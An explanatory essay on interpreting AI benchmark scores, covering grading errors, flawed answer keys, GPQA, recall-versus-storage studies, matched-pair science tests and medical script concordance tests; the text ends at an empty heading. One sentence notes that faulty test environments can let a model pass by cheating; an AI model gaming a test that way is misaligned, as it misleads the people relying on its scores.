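# Does a low benchmark score show a lack of judgement, missing facts or faulty grading?

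## What a low benchmark score can mean

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 88% for the same model after physicists checked the problems, repaired the faulty ones where they could and worked out their own solutions.

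CritPt is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, policymakers take them as a sign of what the technology can do, and researchers use them to see what is still missing. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Read that way, a CritPt score of 32% means that the model can do about a third of research-level physics. A second run scored 88%, although the two scores are not exactly comparable because the second run covered only 54 of the 70 problems and gave the model tools. A reader who saw only the 32% would not know about the higher score.

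### How a score comes about

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, and separately examines the designers' claims about the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Most readers see only the claim, presented as a percentage labelled "reasoning".

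A benchmark's percentage score comes from marks on individual items, each of which is a question or task. The model responds to each item, and a grader compares the response with the answer key, the reference answer that the designers supply, and gives a mark, usually one or zero. The grader can be a matching rule, a program that runs tests, another language model or a person. In the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, which run up to 2024, 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the marking and 41% used nothing else. About 17% used a language model as a judge, and 13% used human ratings. Grading can be stricter for tasks that a model carries out on a computer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 such tasks, the model gets the point for a task only if its result passes all of that task's tests.

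The 32% on CritPt is an average from *CritPt Benchmark*, a results page published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company ran all 70 problems five times each, and a server belonging to the benchmark's designers graded the answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the score is the total marks divided by the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had 113 accepted answers out of 350.

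An average score doesn't show whether a model has a gap in its abilities or is unreliable, which a user would want to know. Suppose two models each take a 100-item test four times. The first solves the same 50 items every time and none of the others, while the second has an even chance of solving each item on each attempt. Both have a mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, of about 50%. But their pass@4, the share of items solved at least once in four attempts, is 50% for the first model and about 94% for the second, because the second has only a one in sixteen chance of failing an item all four times.

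Chance also affects scores on small tests. If 70 items are a sample of all the problems the test could have included, a score of 32% could be off by as much as eleven points either way by chance. Only 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Where a point can go missing

A zero on an item can have at least six causes. The examples below are invented.

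1. The model lacks a fact. An item asks in what year a Welsh village got its first bus service. Nothing in the question helps, and the model guesses wrong.
2. The model has the facts but reasons or judges badly. A timetable in the question shows that the ferry does not run on Saturdays. Asked for the quickest route on a Saturday, the model sends the traveller by ferry.
3. The model slips in the course of a long task. It has 2,000 receipts to add up, goes about it in the right way, and drops a digit somewhere around the 1,400th.
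4. The item is flawed. It asks how far Paris is from London and does not specify a route. The key holds the straight-line distance and the model gives the distance by road.
5. The grader makes an error. The key holds "0.5", the model writes "1/2", and the program that compares them finds no match.
6. The tools or the time allowed are not enough. A task needs a simulation that takes forty minutes, and the software running the test stops the model after thirty.

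A missing fact, bad reasoning and a slip in a long task are all model errors, meaning the model gave a wrong response to a sound item and the grader correctly marked it wrong. Flawed items and grader errors have nothing to do with the model's ability, and the part of a score they produce is a grading artefact. Ansari and colleagues made the same distinction when they reviewed the physics problems, though they call a flawed item a "benchmark error".

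Slips in long tasks are easy to mistake for bad reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates execution, meaning carrying out the steps of a plan, from the plan itself and the knowledge the task needs. It argues that researchers have blamed reasoning or planning for failures of execution. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, if mistakes are independent and nothing catches them. *LEAD* (2026) also describes accuracy falling quickly over long sequences, even when every step is simple.

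Limits on tools and time are harder to classify, because the test's designers may have intended them. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of an academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, without tools. A model that cannot take in images receives only the text of the 272 questions that come with a picture, and the company still marks it on all 1,000. These conditions are reasonable for comparing what models can do unaided, but the resulting score is a bad guide to how a text-only model would do on questions it can read in full. In another of the company's tests, a set of scientific computing tasks, each command the model types must finish within 30 seconds, and longer computations have to run in the background. A model that overlooks this can lose the point even if its science is correct.

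A low score sometimes results from a failure in the system that runs the test. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. Errors in a test environment can also raise scores, because some let a model pass by cheating.

A required output format can also lower a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed ask for answers in a structured form such as JSON, a standard way of laying out data for computers. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out that a model which is bad at producing JSON could appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks. Its low scores would reflect a real weakness in formatting, which the tests were not meant to measure.

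### Recall, reasoning and judgement

Recall is producing a stored fact without working it out. Reasoning is working something out in steps, where the result of one step determines what to try next. Judgement is weighing evidence, or choosing among options, when the relevant facts alone do not settle the answer.

Most items need more than one of these. An invented example asks whether a group of walkers in the Scottish Highlands should go on to a summit. It is one o'clock on a late-November afternoon, and they are two hours' walk from the road. Going on to the summit would add half an hour in total. One walker has a sore knee, and two forecasts disagree about snow.

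To answer well, a model has to recall that the sun sets there at about twenty to four. It has to work out that a party which goes on will reach the road at half past three. And it has to judge whether ten minutes of daylight is enough to spare with a bad knee and doubtful weather, which no fact or sum will decide. A model that sends the party on may have put sunset an hour too late, or added up the times wrongly, or treated ten minutes as plenty. The grader records a zero whichever it was. (Somebody also had to write the answer key, and experienced hill walkers might not all agree with it. This is one reason why judgement is awkward to test with fixed answers.)

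One attempt to tell these causes apart is the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rates each benchmark item on 18 scales according to what it demands of the solver, such as knowledge or reasoning. The ratings let researchers see what a benchmark measures. The paper tests the method on 63 tasks and 15 language models.

A model can recall all the facts it needs and still answer wrongly. Ansari and colleagues examined a physics question about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol applied a correct principle about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land, without checking whether it was valid there. The principle holds for the fragments' positions at a single moment, but the fragments may land at different times.

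*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different division, into memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. It defines memorisation as the near-exact retrieval of a sequence of words that the model has seen before, and this retrieval usually fails if the wording changes much. Its example, from the broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects MMLU, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who has never come across the term cannot derive it from the question.

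Comprehension in their sense depends on learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. In one question from the benchmark CommonsenseQA, Sammy wants to go where the people were, and "populated areas" is one of five possible destinations. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick that answer.

Reasoning they define as a search. The solver moves from the question to the answer through intermediate steps, and both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has turned up so far. Their example, from a logic benchmark called LogiQA, is an argument that a special education programme for children aged three to five improved the chances of those under study, so a similar programme would help all children. The solver has to find the option that best exposes the hole in this, which means trying the options against the argument one after another.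 (The right one is that many of the children had already had some other schooling, unknown to the investigators.)

Recall covers memorisation and a good part of comprehension. The scheme has no separate category for judgement. Its definition of reasoning does help with long tasks, though, because reasoning must involve search, and a fixed series of steps involves none, however long it is. By this definition, adding up 2,000 receipts is not reasoning, so a wrong total does not show that a model reasons badly.

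The three labels, however, describe how a solver reaches an answer. Nwadike and colleagues classify one question from Humanity's Last Exam as memorisation. It asks about a man who, as Kurt Vonnegut remarked, looks like a porcupine in all the pictures. A solver who remembers the remark can recall "Saint Sebastian", but one who has never heard it can still work out the answer by thinking of whom painters often show stuck full of arrows. Both solvers give the same answer and get the same mark. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine a model's written working as well as its answers, though they acknowledge that the working does not always reflect how the model reached them.

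What a benchmark item measures depends partly on the model's training data. A model trained on only three school word problems may have to reason through a fourth, while for a model trained on ten thousand, the next one is closer to completing a familiar pattern. If the training data includes the benchmark's own items or solutions, which researchers call contamination, the model may be able to answer from memory alone. Contamination mostly inflates scores, but a model that owed its high score on an old test to memory will do worse on a new one, and the drop can look like the loss of an ability it never had.

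### Why a hard test may measure very little

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as intelligence and extraversion, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues illustrate it with the puzzle games on LinkedIn, which tells players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" based on how fast they finish. The timing may be accurate to the second, but it is poor evidence of who is smarter. In the review of 445 benchmarks, a little over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and about a fifth did not define what their benchmark was meant to measure.

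Making a test harder does not necessarily make it a better measure of reasoning. Imagine a benchmark that asks for the telephone numbers of 1,000 people picked at random from a large city's directory. If the numbers have seven digits, a guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. A Nobel laureate would score zero, and so would every AI model, unless the directory happened to be in its training data, in which case it might score 100%. Neither score would show how well the person or model reasons.

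It would, however, be an excellent test of whether a model has memorised the directory. The mistake would be to call it a test of intelligence. Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to measure factual knowledge and doesn't claim that it measures intelligence. The benchmark has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and its net score takes points off for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. A low score is fair evidence of missing facts or of too much guessing, and the company reports the two separately.

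Most benchmarks are hard for several reasons, some of which their designers did not intend. An item is harder if it requires a more obscure fact or more steps, but also if its wording is vague or its output format is overly strict. A wrong answer key makes an item hardest of all, because models lose the point more often as they get better at finding the right answer.

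## GPQA: science questions that are hard to look up

Anyone with a copy of the directory can get full marks on the imaginary directory test. A designer can guard against this by letting people search for the answers and favouring questions on which searching does not help. Rein, Hou and colleagues did this for GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", 2023), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

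### How the designers checked the questions

An expert in the field wrote each question, with one right option and three wrong ones. Another expert in the same field tried to answer it, the writer could then revise it, and a third expert tried the revised version. Three skilled non-experts also tried each question, with unrestricted web access. According to the newsletter From the New World, these were doctoral candidates in other fields. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, partly because the designers offered large bonuses for right answers. One of the designers wrote on the NYU website that the whole benchmark cost about $120,000.

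The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%. Guessing at random among four options would get 25%. If people guessed whenever they could not solve a question, the experts solved about 53% of the questions and the non-experts 12%.

When an expert gets a question wrong, as when a model does, the fault may lie with the expert or with the question. The designers read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the answer key, the expert described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the experts' score from 65% to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions could therefore be flawed, although some of the remaining disagreements are probably mistakes the experts did not notice.

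Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The designers chose questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), most of the non-experts also had to get the question wrong, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra now leads with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that top scores are now so high that they barely distinguish between models.

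The best models score well above human experts on Diamond, but it is hard to say by how much. The top model scores 96%. Artificial Analysis shows a figure of 65% for experts alongside its Diamond scores, but the experts got that score on the full set of questions, before any filtering. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark figures, gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond. That isn't a clean baseline either, because the designers picked the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly.

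When a model misses only a few Diamond questions, we can learn little from those misses because the answer key may be wrong. According to the NYU post, some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes, since an expert can agree with a wrong key by luck or for a bad reason. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the 198 questions, or 16, may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered as suspect. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same option, which the key marks wrong. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would an incorrect option plausible enough to mislead strong models.

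If 16 questions are invalid, a model with only seven wrong answers must match the answer key on at least nine of them. The NYU post shows how this can happen with a question on quantum computing that had a badly worded premise and an error in a formula. A physicist who wrote to the designers could still tell which option was meant to be right. So near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect skill at guessing which answer the question writer intended.

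### What "Google-proof" means

The non-experts' 34% shows that a clever outsider with a search engine usually cannot find the answer in half an hour, but not why. A question might need a long chain of reasoning that no web page contains, or background knowledge that takes years to acquire. Lack of background is the more natural explanation for most of the failures, because the non-experts were doing doctorates and so were presumably good at reasoning, yet they did little better than chance.

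From the New World argues on these grounds that GPQA tests highly specific expertise, and that companies are wrong to present it as a test of reasoning. GPQA does seem to test such expertise, but it doesn't follow that the companies are wrong, because a question can need both expertise and reasoning, and the experts, who had the background, still missed about a third of the questions. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes GPQA Diamond as a reasoning benchmark, while acknowledging that it needs a lot of knowledge of the field.

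Inspect's *GPQA* page, in the documentation for a British government toolkit for testing AI models, shows one question from the benchmark, which gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks how far apart their energies could be for physicists to distinguish them. A physicist remembers that shorter-lived states have less sharply defined energies, and then needs one line of arithmetic. A botany PhD candidate could do the arithmetic but might spend half an hour finding the right formula.

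Unlike the botanist, a language model has probably been trained on many physics textbooks, so it can answer some questions that are Google-proof for a human outsider by recalling facts and doing a short calculation. The web test measures how hard it is for a person to acquire the missing knowledge quickly.

Unlike GPQA, tests of short factual questions ask things that are easy to look up. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) had more than 4,000 questions, each with a single short answer that nobody should dispute. A person could look up most of the answers online in a few minutes, but models had to answer from memory, and OpenAI's best models at the time got fewer than half right. AA-Omniscience, described above, is a current benchmark of the same general kind. A low score on such questions does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts.

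### Facts that models store but fail to recall

If a model cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may never have stored the fact. It may also have stored the fact but failed to recall it from that question, and would correctly answer "the Boardwalk" if asked where Oasis played their first gig. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these cases. They used a language model to help write ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, then asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI each question eight times.

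The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appeared. In one test the model had to complete the sentence, and in another it had to answer a question put in place of the sentence. Passing either test was enough. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by removing the text and asking four questions, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. The model had to pass all four. A pass meant getting more than half of the gradable attempts right.

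They tested recall with and without thinking, where the model writes out intermediate working before it answers. They tested storage only without thinking, because a model that thinks might infer a fact it had never stored.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking.

Rare facts were harder to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models, as in the Oasis example. But when the models could choose from a list of options, reverse questions were no harder than the others, and the models could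 often recognise an answer they could not produce.

The gap between storage and recall is partly a product of the definitions. A hypothetical model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass at least one of the two storage tests 99% of the time but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. It would therefore appear unable to recall about a third of the facts it had stored. Real results on related questions are not independent, and a stricter standard for recall is reasonable, because someone who knows a fact should be able to use it in either direction. But the headline gap does not directly measure how much knowledge a model stores and cannot recall.

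The effect of thinking does not depend on this difference, because the models answered the same four questions each time. Thinking let models trained to think recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues concluded that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. They compare this to a person with a name on the tip of their tongue, who gets it by thinking about related things for a while. The evidence is indirect, and some educated guessing may be mixed in, but this explanation fits the results better than the two others they considered. One was that thinking makes answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is right, but the models became more consistent. The other was that thinking lets a model deduce the answer from other facts, but each question asked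 for a single fact that needed no chain of deduction.

Thinking also raised scores on questions about where a band first played, so a large gain from thinking doesn't by itself show that a test needs reasoning. Researchers often conclude that it does when they compare scores with and without thinking. On a GPQA question, the gain might come from a better chain of argument, or from the model remembering the right formula after a few tries.

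Wang and colleagues report evidence that seems to point the other way. They tested 16 openly available models on 24 benchmarks, some mostly requiring knowledge and others mostly requiring reasoning. Telling the models to work step by step raised the average reasoning score for 14 of them but the average knowledge score for only nine, and a statistical test showed no clear effect on knowledge.

The two results are compatible. Most of the knowledge benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used were multiple choice, so the models only had to recognise the right answer, whereas Calderon and colleagues measured recall with questions that offered no options. Calderon and colleagues also found the largest recoveries in models trained to think, while many of the 16 models Wang and colleagues tested were small or older and were only told to work step by step. Small models also store fewer facts, and thinking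 cannot recover a fact that a model hasn't stored. In the recall study, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts.

### The same problem in two sciences

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) separate knowledge from reasoning more directly, using pairs of problems that have the same logical structure but come from different sciences. They argue that if a model solves only one problem in a pair, it must lack the knowledge needed for the other.

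One of the pairs matches a question about a gas with a chemistry question about a weak acid. In the first, the solver has to find the pressure of two moles of an ideal gas that fill 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin. In the second, the solver has to find the pH from the acid's concentration and a constant for how readily the acid splits up. Both have three steps: recall a formula, put in the numbers, and compute. The gas question uses the ideal gas law, and the answer is about 1 atmosphere. The acid question involves taking a square root and a logarithm, and the answer is about 2.9.

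To build the set, Abdaljalil and colleagues collected problems from GPQA Diamond and two easier science benchmarks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate more in earth science. The same model then wrote partners in other sciences for a sample of these problems. Three language models, including Claude, rated each pair on whether the logic matched, the knowledge differed, the difficulty was similar and the problems were complete. Of 429 candidate pairs, 217 passed, and 144 went into the final benchmark after balancing across subjects. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked a sample of 50 candidates and mostly agreed with the models' verdicts.

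The experiment made five comparisons between a model in a "reasoning" configuration and one in a standard configuration. Two of them compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. A "gain" was a problem that the reasoning configuration got right and the standard one got wrong. The argument is that if reasoning mode improved a model's logic, gains should appear on both problems in a pair. In 63 of the 69 cases where a pair had at least one gain (91.3%), only one of the two problems was a gain. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short problems of this kind, reasoning modes mostly help a model find relevant knowledge.

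The experiment gives little support to that conclusion, though it would fit well with the recall study. When the researchers switched reasoning on, the models lost about as many correct answers as they gained. Qwen3-32B gained 21 and lost 20, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. One would expect similar results if the switch did nothing and the answers varied a little by chance. If all the gains in the five comparisons had fallen on problems at random, about 97% of the affected pairs would have had a gain on only one member. The observed 91.3% is slightly lower, so it is not evidence that knowledge was behind the gains.

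The definition of a gain is also a problem, because a model cannot gain on a question that its standard version already solves. Suppose the standard version solves the gas problem but gets the logarithm wrong in the acid problem, and the reasoning version solves both. The model's logic or arithmetic has improved, but because the gain appears on only one of the two problems, the method classifies it as a gain in knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that such uneven gains would inflate their figure.

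Both configurations were also instructed to think step by step. In the 20 pairs of responses the researchers examined, the final answers were about equally long with the reasoning mode on and off. The experiment therefore compared two ways of reasoning in writing, so the near-zero difference does not show that reasoning is useless for such problems.

Some low scores are partly due to unusable responses. Qwen3-32B scored 37% on IsoSci, but about 30% of its responses were cut off, empty or otherwise unusable, and the main analysis counted these as wrong. On the problems where both configurations gave a usable response, accuracy was 54%. In the same study, the model scored 29.8% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning on, barely above chance. Epoch AI measured 70.7% on Diamond for the strongest Qwen 3 model in its collection. The models probably differ in size, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts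 about how the lower score was produced.

Capping response length can greatly lower the score of a model that does a lot of thinking. *The Metanym Game* (2026) ran GPQA Diamond as a side test and at first capped each response at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments models read and write. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, because 103 of its responses contained no readable answer. Of the 95 that did, 86% were correct. Vals AI reports a score of 95.45% for the preview version of the same model. The researchers noticed the problem, raised the cap to 8,192 tokens and asked the unanswered questions again.

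IsoSci also contains at least one flawed item. It asks for the probability that the average concentration of 36 samples of salt solution falls within a certain range. The correct answer is about 0.88, but the answer key lists 0.6247, which is the correct answer to the problem's partner. If a model solved both problems correctly, the grader would still mark one wrong, and the method would attribute the error to missing chemistry knowledge. The pair is also flawed because both problems rest on the same piece of statistics, so they do not require different knowledge.

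Abdaljalil and colleagues found one large difference, between o3-mini, which OpenAI trained for reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini, which it did not. On GPQA Diamond, o3-mini led by 19.2 points, but on IsoSci it trailed by 24.7. The researchers infer that GPQA rewards reasoning while IsoSci rewards efficient recall. This may be right, but o3-mini also scored only 60.0% on MMLU-STEM, a much easier set of science questions on which GPT-4o-mini scored 79.2%. Most of the IsoSci pairs started from that set. A fault in how the program extracted o3-mini's answers could explain both low scores, and only reading the responses would settle whether it does.

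Matched pairs are still a good idea. They would work better with problems that people had solved independently, with several attempts at each, and with models that differ clearly in how much they think. Researchers have also tried sorting existing questions by what they require, on medical tests.

### When the right option disappears

GPQA, most of IsoSci and many other science benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can also score without doing the intended work by picking whichever option looks most plausible. Wang and colleagues tested for this by altering the options in two benchmarks, SciQ (school-level science) and MathQA (mathematical word problems).

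In an invented example, the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. In one altered version, the researchers add "none of the above" as a fifth, wrong option. In the other, they replace Mercury with "none of the above", which becomes the right answer. A model that recalls "Mercury" without relying on the options should get both versions right, but one that picks the most plausible option may choose Venus when Mercury is missing.

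They ran both versions on six models, with and without an instruction to work step by step, for 24 comparisons per version. Adding "none of the above" as a wrong option lowered accuracy by a median of 1.2 percentage points. Making it the right answer lowered accuracy by a median of 34.6 points, and the drop was statistically significant in all 24 comparisons. Working step by step made this drop smaller for some models on MathQA but did not remove it.

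Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models relied on seeing the correct option. The tiny effect of the extra wrong option supports them, since it rules out confusion caused by an unfamiliar list. But a solver can do the work and still rely on the options. A student who calculates 41 and finds only 24, 42 and 60 on the list will suspect a slip, check the sum and choose 42. This is sensible in a normal exam, but it leads to the wrong answer when the right one is missing. "None of the above" also requires more confidence than other options, because the solver has to reject everything else. The 34.6 points therefore reflect both shortcuts and reasonable habits, and the experiment does not separate the two.

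The six models were all fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and the experiment did not include GPQA, so it does not show how much of a leading model's 96% depends on seeing the options. There is some reason to think the options help, though. An expert who had got GPQA's quantum computing question wrong told the designers that the calculation was unnecessary, because a solver could find the right answer by checking which options met two basic conditions. The solver would still have to know the conditions and that they applied, but checking the options against them is easier than deriving the answer without any options.

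## Medical tests: remembered facts and clinical judgement

Some medical exam questions ask for a fact, while others describe a patient and require the test-taker to work out what is wrong. Most medical benchmarks contain both kinds but report a single score. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks into recall and reasoning groups and scored models on each.

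### Sorting the questions

One recall question asks which element causes blind staggers, a disease of livestock. The solver has to remember that the answer is selenium. One reasoning question asks the solver to choose a treatment for a mechanic who suddenly became short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils have contracted. The solver must work out that these signs fit poisoning by a farm pesticide, then recall the antidote.

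The researchers sorted the questions with a classifier, a small language model that predicts from a question's text whether it tests reasoning or knowledge. They trained it on labels from MedXpertQA, a benchmark in which experts had already marked about 1,860 questions as reasoning and 590 as knowledge. On 100 questions kept out of the training, half of each kind, the classifier matched the experts' labels 81% of the time, and two medically trained members of the team matched them 79% of the time. Random guessing would match 50%. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about what counts as reasoning. A much cruder program that used only the number of words in a question matched 72%, because reasoning questions often describe a patient, which makes them longer.

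The classifier put 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. The share was 97.7% for MedBullets, 65.4% for MedQA-USMLE and 8.5% for MedMCQA, which supplies a third of all the questions. If every benchmark counted equally, the average would be about 41%.

Classification errors also make the share uncertain. The team's medical experts checked 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA and agreed with the classifier on 85. If the classifier's mistakes were equally common in both groups, the experts would put about 38% of all the questions in the reasoning group. If all 15 mistakes were in one group, the figure could be as low as 23% or as high as 53%.

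The classifier also put only 3.8% of the GPQA questions in the reasoning group, although Wang and colleagues class GPQA Diamond as a reasoning benchmark. One likely cause is that the classifier was trained on medical questions, where reasoning usually comes with a patient's history, so it may miss reasoning that looks different.

### Why models scored lower on the reasoning questions

Every model scored lower on the reasoning questions than on the recall questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% on recall and 68.9% on reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medicine, scored 56.9% and 44.8%. Thapa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are weaker at reasoning than at recall.

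Most of the gap between recall and reasoning scores probably arises because models do badly on both kinds of MedXpertQA question, and MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the recall questions. In the paper's 2025 preprint, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 got 93.2% of the recall questions in MedQA-USMLE right, but only 37.5% of those in MedXpertQA.

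Suppose DeepSeek-R1 had done exactly as well on the reasoning questions in each benchmark as it did on the recall questions in the same benchmark. Its overall reasoning score would still have been only about 66%, close to its actual 64.3%. The mix of benchmarks therefore accounts for more than nine points of the 11-point gap. The same calculation for GPT-4o accounts for about ten of its 14.5 points. (These figures are rough, because some benchmarks have very few recall questions.)

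The 2026 version keeps the preprint's main figures and adds two benchmarks with free-text answers, one mainly about facts and the other about diagnosis. Models again did worse on reasoning, but this is also largely a comparison between benchmarks.

Telling a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to work step by step raised its recall score by 8.5 points and its reasoning score by 4.7. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models retrieve stored facts.

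In another experiment, the researchers started each model's response with a sentence that proposed a wrong option and expressed doubt about it. The score of MedReason-8B, another small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, mostly because it gave the suggested option as its answer, while o4-mini's score barely changed. This experiment comes closer to testing judgement, because the result depends on how much weight the model gives a doubtful suggestion.

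*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) examines each step of a model's written working instead of sorting whole questions into two groups. It checks each step's facts against outside sources and separately measures how far the step narrows down the answer. A step can bring a model closer to the right answer even when the fact it relies on is false. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) divides medical tasks into five levels, with medical terms at the bottom, diagnosis in the middle, and treatment planning and long conversations near the top.

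Thapa and colleagues told their annotators to count diagnostic judgement as reasoning, so their reasoning score does not measure judgement alone. Most of their questions have one correct option, which leaves little room for experts to disagree. Medical schools have a different kind of test for cases where experts disagree.

### How a script concordance test works

In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case, a possible diagnosis or plan, and a new finding, then rates how far the finding should shift the diagnosis or plan. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends the format for ambiguous situations that ordinary exams measure poorly. The name comes from "illness scripts", experienced doctors' organised knowledge of how a disease usually looks and develops.

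Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give an example. A 63-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The doctor suspects a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream every day. The examinee chooses one of five answers:

- −2: a stroke is ruled out, or almost
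- −1: a stroke is less likely
- 0: a stroke is neither more nor less likely
- +1: a stroke is more likely
- +2: a stroke is certain, or almost

To make the answer key, a panel of experienced doctors takes the same test. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* describes one such exam at an Indian medical school, with a panel of ten.

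Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. An examinee who answers +1 earns 6/6, or one point. Answering 0 earns 3/6, or half a point, and +2 earns 1/6, or about 0.17. The other two answers earn nothing. The final score is the average credit over all items, as a percentage.

The experts would average 0.77 out of 1 on this item, since six would earn one point, three half a point and one 0.17. Random guessing would average 0.33. A score of 68% on such a test therefore does not mean that the examinee got a third of the items wrong, and the gap between a guesser and an expert is much narrower than the full scale.

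### What language models scored

In a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave 750 of these items to ten language models. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the items came from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets had never been public, which makes contamination less likely. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

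OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

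The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and those trained for reasoning "underused the 0 response", a phrase from the paper quoted in Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. The new finding was irrelevant in about 30% of the items. The models treated it as significant about 90% of the time, according to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview with McCoy in the student newspaper The Gateway.

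If a model earns an average of 0.4 points when it wrongly shifts a diagnosis on one of these items, this habit would lower its score on the whole test by about 16 percentage points (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6).

A University of Alberta release, *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), suggests that some recent work to improve reasoning has made models more overconfident. The overall scores only partly support this. In the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which covered four models, the reasoning model o1-preview scored about five points below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the final study.

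### Missing facts and confusing labels

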